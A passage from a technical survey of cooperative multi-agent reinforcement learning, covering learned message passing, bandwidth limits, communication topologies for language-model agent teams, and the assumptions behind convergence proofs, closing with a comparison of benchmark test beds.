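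c_j = Σ α_ji v_i

where d is the length of the signature, and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If the two teammates holding 4 and 9 have match scores of 0 and 2, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The receiver gets 8.4 instead of 6.5, ignoring the weight it can also give to its own message.

Messages arrive one step later. During training, a centralised critic reads all the agents' hidden states and actions. Das and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over five runs:

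| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, four junctions and up to 20 cars | 74.1% | 78.9% | 84.6% with one round, 97.1% with two |
| Four agents looking for shapes of three different colours | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Four agents looking for a fireplace in a 3D house | 62.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% |

On the traffic task, the second round of messages added more than attention did, and messages of a single number worked almost as well as messages of 64. When all four agents were looking for the same colour, attention added nothing, and agents reached 89.5% with or without it. Targeting helps when a fact matters to one teammate but not to another. It doesn't save bandwidth, because every agent still broadcasts to everyone and the receivers do the weighting.

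### Adding messages to a value method or a central critic

In a value-based method, each agent's utility becomes Q_i(h_i, m_−i, a_i), and the sum or mixing network does not change. Pina and colleagues add messages to VDN and QMIX in this way. IGM still holds because the agents receive their messages before they choose. Messages also let the method represent more useful joint values. In the colour game, for example, agent 1's utilities can now favour the right word.

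Training has to recompute the messages, because those in the replay buffer came from older networks and gradients can't reach the sender through stored numbers. The buffer should therefore hold the observations, and the trainer should rerun the senders' networks on each batch. The target network also needs the next step's messages.

Pina and colleagues add a second loss that trains a network to predict each agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. Their supporting theorem states that knowing the earlier messages can't increase uncertainty about the next observation. This is true of any extra variable, including pure noise, so the evidence for the loss comes from their experiments, where they report large gains over earlier methods.

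With a central critic, the actors receive the messages. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) uses MAPPO with a value function that takes all the agents' encoded observations, while each actor takes its own encoded observation and a summary of the messages. The critic doesn't need the messages because it already has the observations they are based on. In tasks that require memory, it would also need the agents' histories.

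### Narrow and unreliable links

In CommNet the hidden state doubles as the message, so a shorter message also leaves the agent less room for its own reasoning. The system that Canesse and colleagues built, SLIM, gives messages a separate encoder. They also propose a common budget for comparing methods:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that an agent sends to, k is the number of rounds per step, d is how many numbers a message contains, and β is the limit. TarMAC's 16-number signature and 32-number value, sent to everyone in two rounds, need 1 × 2 × 48 = 96. The budget is measured in numbers rather than bits, so a one-bit message uses as much of it as a 32-bit one. On four tasks that require communication, SLIM's performance declined only slightly as β shrank.

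Other recent work reports substantial savings:

- Duan (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that simply shortening messages consistently hurt coordination. Drawing each message from a learned probability distribution, with a penalty on how much information it carries, matched or beat the baselines with 67–83% fewer numbers. The tests included both versions of the StarCraft benchmark.
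- Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine compressed messages with a learned gate that decides when to send. They report 71.4% less bandwidth and a 181.8% improvement over agents without messages. That is 2.8 times the baseline's score, which could be a large or a small gain depending on how poor the baseline was.
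- *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) makes the expected message length in bits a smooth function of the message, so that gradient descent can shorten it directly.

IC3Net, a successor to CommNet, gives each agent a gate that controls whether it sends messages. Canesse and colleagues found that the gate stayed open in fully cooperative tasks. An agent gains little by staying silent when the team shares one reward and sending messages carries no penalty.

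*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes links with limited bandwidth from links that lose messages, and warns that compression isn't the same as robustness. A short message has less redundancy, so losing it may do more damage. Small loss rates also add up. If five agents each send a message to the other four, and each delivery independently fails 5% of the time, all 20 arrive in only 36% of steps. With two rounds per step, that falls to 13%. Saving bandwidth therefore doesn't show that a team can cope with an unreliable radio link. A designer who expects losses should drop and delay messages during training at the rates the real link will have.

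### Language-model agents that choose whom to talk to

A communication topology is the graph of who sends messages to whom. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes methods that learn this graph, such as GA-Comm, MAGIC and FlowComm. Two systems from 2026 learn such graphs for teams of language models, where each exchange uses tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Both leave the language models unchanged and train only a small network that selects which agents communicate.

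Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, let each agent choose among six actions in every round: work alone, broadcast to all, query one teammate, collect from all, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. The choices together define the graph. Three agents work for two or three rounds, and a final model combines their answers. The reward for a task is

R = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × min(tokens / 10,000, 1)

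when the language model is GPT-OSS-120B. A correct answer that takes 5,000 tokens earns 1.20. The token penalty can never exceed 0.10, so it mostly separates correct answers that differ in cost.

QMIX's mixing network is the centralised part, and it is used only during training, when it receives all the agents' observations and statistics about the graph. However, each agent's own network also processes features from the agents it is linked to and from their neighbours, so the agents have to exchange these features before deciding whom to talk to next. This exchange adds little overhead for programs in one data centre, but it makes execution depend on communication beyond the text messages.

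Jiang and colleagues trained on 15 examples in each of three domains and tested on seven benchmarks of coding, reasoning and competition mathematics. With GPT-OSS-120B, their method averaged 72.73% accuracy, compared with 68.60% for AutoGen, the best competitor, and 48.73% for one model alone. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it averaged 66.90%, compared with 64.88% for the best competitor. On the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro, their method used 112,000 tokens, about 1,600 per question, while other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. The learned policy mostly broadcast on hard mathematics and often worked alone on coding tasks that a single model could already solve.

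Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, built ACTS to improve on this. Its agents can also switch off entirely. An attention layer that takes the agents' roles into account selects partners whose relevance score is above average, and the mixing network, again used only in training, weights each agent according to its incoming and outgoing links. Li and colleagues compared ACTS with Agent Q-Mix on nine benchmarks:

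| | One model | Agent Q-Mix | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B | 57.77% | 71.83% | 75.01% |
| Average accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.79% | 63.24% | 69.43% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages), GPT-OSS-120B | 20.00%, 5,800 tokens | 40.00%, 8,700 tokens | 46.67%, 7,100 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.40%, 4,500 tokens | 38.40%, 7,900 tokens | 43.20%, 6,400 tokens |

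The token counts are averages per question. On HotpotQA, ACTS more than doubled a single model's accuracy while using 22% more tokens. On the first 250 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it got two more right than a single model while using 42% more tokens, and Agent Q-Mix did worse than the single model. Li and colleagues report that ACTS used on average 15.42% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix with GPT-OSS-120B and 13.84% fewer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their counts for these two benchmarks imply savings of 17–19%.

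The evidence for the new mixing network is weaker. Replacing it with QMIX's lowered accuracy to 71.83% and 63.24%, which are exactly Agent Q-Mix's averages on the two models. If that variant is Agent Q-Mix, it also chooses partners differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixing network.

ACTS is also less decentralised than its description suggests, because each agent's attention layer takes the hidden states of all its teammates as input before the agent decides whether to communicate. This step would fail if each agent ran as a separate program with only its own inputs.

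Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 20.00% of the 2026 AIME mathematics problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 86.67% in Li and colleagues'. This gap must come from differences in prompts, settings or grading, and is much bigger than any gain from the topology. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

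### What Agent Q-Mix's convergence proof assumes

Jiang and colleagues prove that training converges to the optimal joint values, and eventually to the optimal policy if the best joint action is always better than the rest by a fixed margin. They make five assumptions:

| Assumption | Does the trained system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Finitely many joint states and actions, with one table entry for each pair | No. A network replaces the table |
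| Bounded rewards | Yes. The reward lies between −0.10 and 1.25 |
| Training tries every joint action in every state infinitely often | No. Training lasts 50 episodes per domain |
| Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace | No. The listed learning rate is fixed at 0.0005 |
| QMIX can represent the optimal joint values exactly | Unknown, and doubtful |

Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions. Fifty episodes of three rounds contain 150 joint decisions, too few to try every joint action even once in a single state. The team's rewards conflict with QMIX's monotonic restriction if, for example, one broadcast helps the team while a second only repeats it and incurs a penalty.

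The proof is also for ordinary tabular Q-learning on the joint values. It assumes that the final values fit QMIX's restricted form, but the intermediate tables need not, so a QMIX network couldn't follow the same sequence of updates. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks typically reach approximate fixed points without exact global guarantees. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the trained policy to be optimal, and the evidence for the system comes from its benchmark results.

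### Testing whether the messages matter

Most of the comparisons above train one team with messages and another without. This measures what a channel can add to a task. To find out whether a trained team actually relies on its messages, the designer has to interfere with them while the networks stay fixed. It helps to replay the same starting situations and random seeds in each condition, and to record the return every time:

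1. **Block.** Replace each incoming message with that sender's average message from normal play. Zeros are simpler, but the network may never have received them in training, so a drop in return could come from the unfamiliar input.
2. **Delay.** Deliver each message one step late, then two, then more.
3. **Scramble.** Replace each message with one that the same agent sent at the same step of a different episode. The messages still look normal but no longer match the situation.
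4. **Lose.** Drop individual messages at random, at rates from 1% up to well beyond what the real link should produce.

Suppose a team scores 90 when its communication link works and 55 when its messages are scrambled, while a team trained without messages scores 75. Communication adds 15 points when the link works, but scrambled messages leave the team 20 points below the one trained without messages. The communicating team therefore needs a fallback, such as switching to the policy trained without messages when the link fails.

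If blocking messages lowers the return but scrambling them doesn't, the agents probably depend on receiving a typical input rather than on its content. If a one-step delay does little harm, the designer can use a slower link. Repeating the tests one link at a time shows which ones affect the return, and five agents have only 20 directed links to test. Attention weights can't replace these tests, since an agent may give a message a high weight and still choose the same action without it.

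The same method works for language models, where an agent can receive a teammate's answer to a different question or no answer at all. Jiang and colleagues ran a related test in which one of the three agents deliberately gave wrong answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 92.86% to 90.00%, or two questions out of 70, while AutoGen lost 10 points, or seven questions. Another control is a single model with the whole team's token budget, because extra computation alone may explain part of a team's gain. If neither blocking nor scrambling lowers the return, it is simplest to remove the channel and retrain.

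## Which convergence guarantees exist and why they miss the deep methods

Agent Q-Mix has a convergence proof, but the trained system breaks its assumptions, which is not unusual. Convergence proofs exist for several CTDE methods and for independent learners, but each one either assumes something that deep training lacks, such as a table instead of a network or a state that every agent sees, or guarantees less than the team optimum. Part of this gap comes from the problem itself and would remain with any algorithm, and the rest comes from how people train neural networks.

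### Limits that no algorithm can remove

In 2002 Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the team optimum of a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems, called NEXP-complete, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The single-agent version, in which the agent sees only part of the state, is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably intractable too, but nobody has proved this.

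The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and two possible observations. Over four steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation sequences. A deterministic policy picks an action for each sequence, so each agent has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies, and there are about a billion pairs of policies. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

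*ACPO* describes convergence to the optimum as straightforward when training uses one joint policy, because the team then acts as a single agent. Separate policies are harder to optimise because the value of agent 1's action depends on what agent 2 would do after each history it might have had.

Aiming for a Nash equilibrium instead doesn't remove the difficulty. An efficient algorithm needs the agents to share information and their observations to reveal enough about the state. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) proves that with only one of these conditions, computing even an approximate equilibrium of a cooperative game is PSPACE-hard.

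If the agents remember everything, there are at least (OA)^(h−1) possible combinations of shared and private information at step h, where O and A are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. In the example above both are 4, so step 10 has at least 16⁹, or about 69 billion, combinations, however the agents divide the information. Deep methods compress these histories into a recurrent network's memory, and none of the theorems below covers what the network learns to keep.

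These hardness results are worst-case, so they rule out an algorithm that is efficient for all teams but not good results on a particular one. For example, a StarCraft battle in which each unit sees nearly everything that matters may be far easier than the worst case.

### Difficulties that training adds

Convergence proofs for single-agent policy gradients rely on gradient dominance, which means that the size of the gradient limits how far the policy is from the best one, so a policy that the gradient can't improve is optimal. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) shows that with several agents the property holds only for one agent at a time, while its teammates' policies stay fixed. In the running payoff game, the gradient can't improve the policies of two agents that both play B, yet they would earn 8 more if both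 played A.

Teammates that learn at the same time can also get stuck in a cycle of reacting to each other's changes, as in the stay-or-switch game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) prevents this by having each agent move only a fraction of the way to its best response at every update.

Neural networks cause trouble even with one agent when they learn from their own estimates and from old data. A textbook example needs only one weight, w. The first of two states has the estimated value w and leads to the second, which has the estimated value 2w and ends the episode. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

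- an update on the first state turns w into w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w;
- an update on the second state turns w into w + 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 2w) = 0.6w.

If the data contain both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by 0.65, so w soon approaches zero. If a replay buffer supplies the first state seven times as often as the second, w grows without limit. VDN's values diverge for the same reason. QMIX and MADDPG also combine the three ingredients: function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from older policies. MAPPO avoids most of the old data, but its critic still learns partly from its own estimates.

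Finally, the algorithms people run differ from the ones theorists analyse. In practice, PPO trains on each batch several times, recurrent networks train on short windows, and agents share weights. Each of these may do little harm, but a proof that assumes exact gradients no longer applies. Some papers acknowledge this. *FedCritic* (2026), a PPO-based method for allocating radio resources in mobile networks, includes a theorem about how neighbouring critics mix their parameters, but describes global convergence of the full training loop as "beyond scope".

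### Local convergence with a central critic

In an early guarantee for a central critic, Foerster and colleagues' COMA paper shows that the gradient of the team's return comes arbitrarily close to zero as training continues. A product of separate policies is still one differentiable policy, so a convergence theorem for single-agent actor-critic methods applies to it. The lemma gives no convergence rate, and training may end at a poor local optimum.

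COMA's convergence proof requires a "compatible" critic, one whose gradient matches the gradient of the policy's logarithm, and actors that change much more slowly than the critic. COMA's actual critic is an ordinary multi-layer network, which doesn't meet the first condition.

### Markov potential games

The largest group of results concerns Markov potential games. These games have a single function Φ of the joint policy such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own return changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Games in which all agents share one reward always belong to this class, because the shared return can serve as Φ. The class also includes games in which the agents' interests conflict in certain states. A game can have a potential function in every state but none overall, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next.

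Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent learners converge in such games. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's return and Φ change equally when that agent changes its policy, so they have the same gradient with respect to that policy.
2. Agents that each follow their own gradient at the same time are therefore performing gradient ascent on Φ.
3. Φ is smooth, so ascent with small steps gets close to a point with zero slope in O(1/ε²) iterations.
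4. Gradient dominance for each agent then implies that no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone. Such a joint policy is called an ε-Nash equilibrium.

This version assumes exact gradients. Gradient estimates from sampled episodes become very noisy when a policy gives an action almost no probability, so the agents occasionally choose random actions, and the bound rises to O(1/ε⁶) iterations.

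Later work lowered these bounds. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the explicit dependence on the number of states and allowed values that are linear in given features. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used natural policy gradients, which adjust each step to how much it changes the policy. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) lists a 2022 method that reduces noise in the gradient estimates.

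| Result | What the agents know | Bound | Growth when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² iterations | 4 times |
| Sun and colleagues | Exact values | 1/ε iterations, after a finite threshold | 2 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled episodes | 1/ε⁶ iterations | 64 times |
| Ding and colleagues | Samples, with linear values | 1/ε⁵ samples | 32 times |
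| Less noisy gradients | Sampled episodes | 1/ε^4.5 iterations | 23 times |

The two exact results aren't comparable with the other three because they don't account for estimation. Research on this class continues with *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), which covers games where the potential only approximately tracks the agents' incentives.

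The fast rate also hides constants that depend on the run. For a game with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues bound the average gain available to an agent that changes alone, over K updates, by

(2/K) × (1 + 2√n / (cδ))

where n is the number of agents, c is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions during training, and δ is the smallest gap between an agent's best and next-best action. Both can be tiny. With four agents and c = δ = 0.1, reaching an average of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates, and with c = 0.001 it takes 8 million.

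The running payoff game fits this theorem once its payoffs are rescaled so that −12 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1. Agents that start by choosing actions at random give B and C a combined probability of 2/3, and each has an expected payoff 1.33 points higher than A's, or 0.067 after rescaling. This probability and payoff gap only grow during training, so the bound is 129/K, and the average gain falls below 0.01 within about 13,000 updates. The agents still end up earning 0 instead of 8.

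None of these proofs involves a central critic. In theory, independent learners with a shared reward and an observed state already reach a Nash equilibrium, so any benefit from pooling information must come from better value estimates or arise under partial observability.

### Potential games with hidden states

Jordan and Kamgarpour extend the approach to agents that see only their own observations and don't communicate. They describe their result as the first proof for independent learning under partial observability. It requires two strong conditions: each agent must have its own state, and its teammates' actions must not affect that state. The agents therefore interact only through the reward. Transmitters that share a radio channel can meet these conditions, but soldiers who shoot at each other can't.

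The other condition, filter stability, requires old information to lose its relevance quickly. The distance between any two beliefs about the state must shrink by at least a fixed fraction ρ at every step, which happens when the state changes randomly enough and the observations are noisy enough. An agent can then act on only its last m observations and actions, with an error in the return of at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1) over H steps.

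If an episode has 50 steps and the gap between beliefs halves at each one, bringing the error below 0.1 requires a window of 18 observations. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, such windows, and the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each. The theorem also guarantees only that some joint policy produced during training, not necessarily the last, is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

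The main advance is that the number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. This number is quasi-polynomial in the other quantities, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For n = 1,000, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for the polynomial n³ and 10³⁰¹ for the exponential 2ⁿ.

### MA-Trace: a proof about the critic

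MA-Trace is an actor-critic method that collects data with many parallel workers, whose copies of the policy lag behind the latest version. Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this lag by weighting each step with the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, capped, usually at 1. By their theorem, repeating the corrected value update converges to a unique fixed point.

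The fixed point is the value of a policy between the workers' policy and the current one. If the workers chose two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the current policy would choose them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the method takes the smaller probability for each action, 0.4 and 0.2, and rescales them to 2/3 and 1/3. The critic learns the value of the resulting policy, which neither the workers nor the actors follow. If every state has these probabilities and the discount is 0.99, each update multiplies the largest error by at most 0.994, so 1,000 updates reduce it to about 0.2% of its original size or less.

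Zawalski and colleagues write that the theorem "guarantees convergence", but the proof keeps both policies fixed. It covers how the critic learns, not how the actors use its estimates to update their policies, so the actors could still cycle or settle into a poor equilibrium. The theorem also requires the critic's input to contain all the information relevant to what happens next. The true state meets this requirement by definition, but the agents' combined observations may not.

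### MAPPG: a claim of global optimality

MAPPG targets relative overgeneralisation directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the critic's value Q in each actor's update with a "polarised" version:

exp( α (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_current)) ) / β

where a_current is the joint action the policies now favour, and α and β are positive constants. The exponential stretches the gap between the best joint action and the others and squeezes the differences among the rest, so a bad result with a clumsy partner does less damage.

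In the running game with random partners, α = 0.2 turns payoffs of 8, 0 and −12 into 4.95, 1 and 0.09, up to a common factor. A now averages (4.95 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 1.71, while B and C average 0.70, so both agents move towards A. Chen and colleagues prove that this works whenever α exceeds

log(1/p) / gap

where p is the probability that the teammates play their parts of the best joint action, and the gap is the difference between the best and second-best joint values. Here that is log(3)/8, or 0.14.

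The proof assumes that every agent sees the state, that there is one best joint action, that each policy is a table of softmax scores, and that the joint values, Q, stay fixed. It also assumes that while an agent learns, its teammates keep their initial policies. The theorem therefore shows that the agents find the best joint action under a given Q, but not that Q is correct. The actual algorithm uses learned critics and the teammates' current policies, and it caps the polarised value to prevent very large updates. Chen and colleagues report that using the teammates' current policies instead of their initial ones caused no harm in their experiments.

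The method becomes more fragile as teams grow and gaps shrink. With ten agents that each play their part with probability 1/3 and a gap of 0.1, α must exceed 99. An error of 0.05 in the critic then changes the polarised value by a factor of 140. The theory avoids this problem only because it assumes that Q has no errors.

### What sharing information buys

Liu and Zhang look for conditions that make hidden-state problems tractable. They divide what the agents know into common information, which all of them have, and private information. An imagined coordinator sees only the common information and gives each agent a rule that turns that agent's private information into an action. The coordinator faces a fully observed problem with rules as its actions, and can plan backwards from the last step.

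For this to work, the common information must lead to the same conclusions about the state and the private information whatever policies the agents followed earlier. Several forms of sharing satisfy this, such as agents that learn each other's observations and actions one step late. The observations must also satisfy a condition called γ-observability:

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁ for all beliefs b and b′

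Here b and b′ are probability distributions over states, and Oᵀb is the distribution of joint observations that b predicts. The condition requires different beliefs to predict noticeably different observations. It holds, for example, for a sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. It applies to the team's joint observations, so individual agents may see very little.

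Under these conditions the coordinator can forget all but the recent common information at a small cost. Liu and Zhang's algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium with samples and computation of order

(AO)^( Cγ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε)) )

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps and C a constant. The bound is quasi-polynomial but still enormous, and halving γ multiplies the exponent by more than 16.

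Reaching the team optimum is harder because the coordinator must find the best combination of rules at every step, which is NP-hard even with two agents. Liu and Zhang identify three structures that make it tractable: only one agent at a time affects the state, the agents' private information is nested so that each knows everything the one below it knows, or the problem splits into separate parts. For teams that share everything one step late, their theorem requires the third structure, with separate dynamics and a reward that is the sum of individual rewards, so the agents have almost nothing left to coordinate.

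This theorem assumes that agents share information while they act. Liu and Zhang mention centralised training as a motivation, but their policies take the common information as input. Agents trained with QMIX or MAPPO receive nothing from their teammates during execution, so the common information is empty and the team is back in the hard general case. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that learn what to share. Its algorithms also have proofs, provided that an agent whose observations depend on a teammate's action also knows what that teammate knew. Without the paper's structural conditions, the problem can become intractable again.

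### What the simulator's state buys

CTDE also gives the learner access to the true state during training, and Cai and colleagues work out what that saves. The clearest results are for a single agent:

| The agent's observations | Samples without the state | Samples with the state in training | Computation with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last k steps reveal the state | Exponential in k | Polynomial, even if k is unknown | Polynomial |
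| γ-observable | Quasi-polynomial | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |

In the second case, access to the state reduces the data needed but not the computation. Planning already takes quasi-polynomial time, and no information from the simulator can change this.

Giving the critic the state doesn't guarantee this saving. Cai and colleagues prove that the plain method, in which the critic receives the state and history and the actor receives only the history, still needs super-polynomially many samples on some γ-observable problems. After each batch of episodes, the method updates the policy only at the histories that occurred in them, so its computation grows in step with its data. Since the total computation has to be super-polynomial, the number of episodes must be too.

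Their alternative learns a belief function, which estimates the probability of each state from a short window of recent observations and actions, and then updates the policy at every window z:

π_new(a | z) ∝ π_old(a | z) × exp( η × average of Q(z, s, a) over the believed states s )

where η is a step size. This does much more work per episode. To learn the beliefs, the method explores with policies that read the state and ignores states that it can hardly ever reach.

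The result in the first row of the table extends to several agents only if each agent can work out the state from its own information. The learner then trains a decoder for each agent and a joint policy that takes the state as input, with polynomial samples and computation. If the agents can identify the state only by pooling their information, the problem remains PSPACE-hard, even with the simulator. Tasks that need a team are usually like this, as when one agent sees a target that another must reach.

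For γ-observable teams with suitable sharing, the number of samples is of order H⁴SAO/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. A and O count joint actions and observations, so A alone is 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each. The guarantee is also weak for games that aren't strictly competitive. The theorem guarantees only a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may follow a shared random signal and none gains by deviating from it alone. Both agents playing B in the running game is such an equilibrium.

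Cai and colleagues tested their methods on randomly generated single-agent problems with two or three states, and the methods beat the plain one. They acknowledge that testing on deep benchmarks would need considerable engineering, and that the theory assumes exact state information, while real training may provide a delayed or biased state. Results from deep experiments match the theory on copying a teacher. In the single-agent study *PIGDreamer* (2025), a student distilled from a teacher with privileged information performed far worse.

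### Proofs that cover neural networks

Two results do include neural networks. One, *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), proves convergence for an actor-critic method with very wide networks. Its agents are identical and move between connected states, as cars move between zones of a city, and each reacts only to the proportion of agents nearby. Because the proof uses these proportions in place of individual teammates, it can't describe a team with distinct roles.

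*Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proves convergence to a global optimum in a finite number of steps. The agents train without a central coordinator and average information with their neighbours. The theorem assumes that every state remains reachable from every other and that the critic's network can closely approximate the true values of any policy.

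These conditions can't be enough for agents with separate policies. The running payoff game has one state and nine payoffs, which a small network can store, yet separate policies that follow the exact gradient from a random start still end at a payoff of 0. The result must also depend on how well separate policies can represent the team's best changes, which is difficult in coordination traps.

### The guarantees against methods in use

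| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Endpoint | Rate | Deep method, and what fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central-critic gradient (COMA) | Compatible critic, slow actors | Gradient near zero | None | COMA: its critic isn't compatible |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Observed state, policy tables | ε-Nash equilibrium | 1/ε² exact, 1/ε⁶ sampled | IPPO: agents see only part of the state |
| Ding and colleagues | Observed state, linear values | ε-Nash equilibrium | 1/ε⁵ samples | MAPPO: its critic learns its own features |
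| Sun and colleagues | Exact values, c and δ not near zero | Small average gain from changing alone | 1/ε | MAPPO: its values are estimates |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Separate dynamics, filter stability | ε-Nash equilibrium | Quasi-polynomial | IPPO on StarCraft: units affect one another |
| Liu and Zhang | Sharing while acting, γ-observability | ε-Nash equilibrium, or team optimum with extra structure | Quasi-polynomial | QMIX: agents share nothing while acting |
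| Cai and colleagues | Exact state in training, plus decodable states or sharing | An equilibrium | Polynomial samples | MAPPO: updates only the histories it visits |
| Zawalski and colleagues | Fixed policies, critic that reads the state | Values of a blended policy | Error shrinks by a fixed factor | MA-Trace: its policies keep changing |
| Chen and colleagues | Observed state, fixed values, frozen teammates | Best joint action under those values | None | MAPPG: values and teammates change |

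Local observations would be the first thing to break HATRPO's guarantee of monotonic improvement. The failures in the table have different causes, including what the agents observe, how the critic is built and policies that keep changing during training. A larger network alone would not remove most of them.

### What the guarantees are good for

One view is that proofs about idealised algorithms tell designers what to build. MA-Trace supports this view. Its ratio weights come from the theory, and when Zawalski and colleagues removed them while training with 30 workers, learning became unstable and the final results were poor.

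*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) also uses theory as intuition about convergence and doesn't claim a proof for its transformer. A leader first picks a common signal, and the agents then choose their actions given that signal. Known results for tabular methods suggest that the amount of training needed grows with the number of signals plus the sum of the agents' action counts. With eight signals and five agents with ten actions each, that total is 58, compared with 100,000 joint actions.

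*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studies teams that include members the learner doesn't control. One of its assumptions holds only once the value networks have converged, but in a coordination game, a critic given every member's history still led to a near-optimal policy much sooner than one given only the controlled agents' histories.

Negative results can be even more useful to a designer. When the agents can identify the state only by pooling their observations, the hardness theorems suggest that adding a radio link or a better sensor may help more than training for longer.

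The opposing view is that these theorems reveal little about any particular training run. In 2022, Ding and colleagues noted that the impressive results of multi-agent policy gradients with function approximation had no theoretical foundation, and Gu and colleagues wrote that centralised training "has not been supported or analyzed theoretically". Work by Liu and Zhang and by Cai and colleagues has since provided theory for centralised training, but not for the deep versions that people train.

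MA-Trace also supports this view, since its theorem covers the version that performed worse on StarCraft. The theorem holds for a critic that reads the true state but may fail for one that reads the agents' combined observations. In the StarCraft tests, the observation critic did slightly better overall, and on two hard maps the state critic learned much more slowly and often failed.

The first view seems right about the parts of an algorithm, and the second about the trained team. A proof can explain why removing a correction makes training unstable, because that effect doesn't depend on every assumption holding exactly. Whether a particular run reaches a good joint policy depends on the starting point, the exploration and the reward. The theorems either leave these open or take them as given. On the map 3s_vs_5z, MA-Trace's agents learned to keep their opponents alive because this earned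 more reward than killing them, and their median win rate was 0%. A proof that training reaches the team optimum would not have revealed this problem, because the fault lay in the reward.

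## Comparing algorithms by experiment

Researchers train algorithms on shared tasks and compare the scores because proofs don't show whether a particular training run will end in a good joint policy. Scores depend on the task, the settings and luck as well as the algorithm, and several early rankings changed after researchers tuned the losing method.

### The test beds

| Test bed | What the agents do | What it tests | What it leaves out |
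|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | Two or three dots cover landmarks, chase a target or signal where to go | Basic coordination, at little computing cost | Hidden information, in most of the tasks |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | 2 to 27 units fight an army that the game controls | Control of many units, such as concentrating fire on one enemy | Variety, since each map always has the same units and starting positions |
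| SMACv2 | The same, with random units and positions | Reacting to situations the team has not met before | Facts that only one teammate knows, except in a special mode |
| Hanabi | Two to five players build card sequences, each seeing every hand but their own | Working out what a teammate's move implies | Large teams and simultaneous moves |
| Google Research Football | A few players try to score against scripted opponents | Passing and timing | Hidden information, since every player observes the full state |
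| Level-Based Foraging | Agents pick up food that may need several of them at once | Joint exploration with rare rewards | Complicated movement |
| Robotic warehouse | Robots that see a 3 × 3 area deliver shelves | Long action sequences before any reward, and congestion | Agents with different abilities |

SMAC became the standard test for CTDE, and many algorithms became known through their results on it. Its weakness is that a team can do well on many maps while observing almost nothing. If a task always starts the same way and follows fixed rules, it has an optimal joint policy that follows a fixed list of actions, because the step number determines everything else. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how close SMAC comes to this by training agents that received only the step number and their own agent number, although the true state was still available during training.

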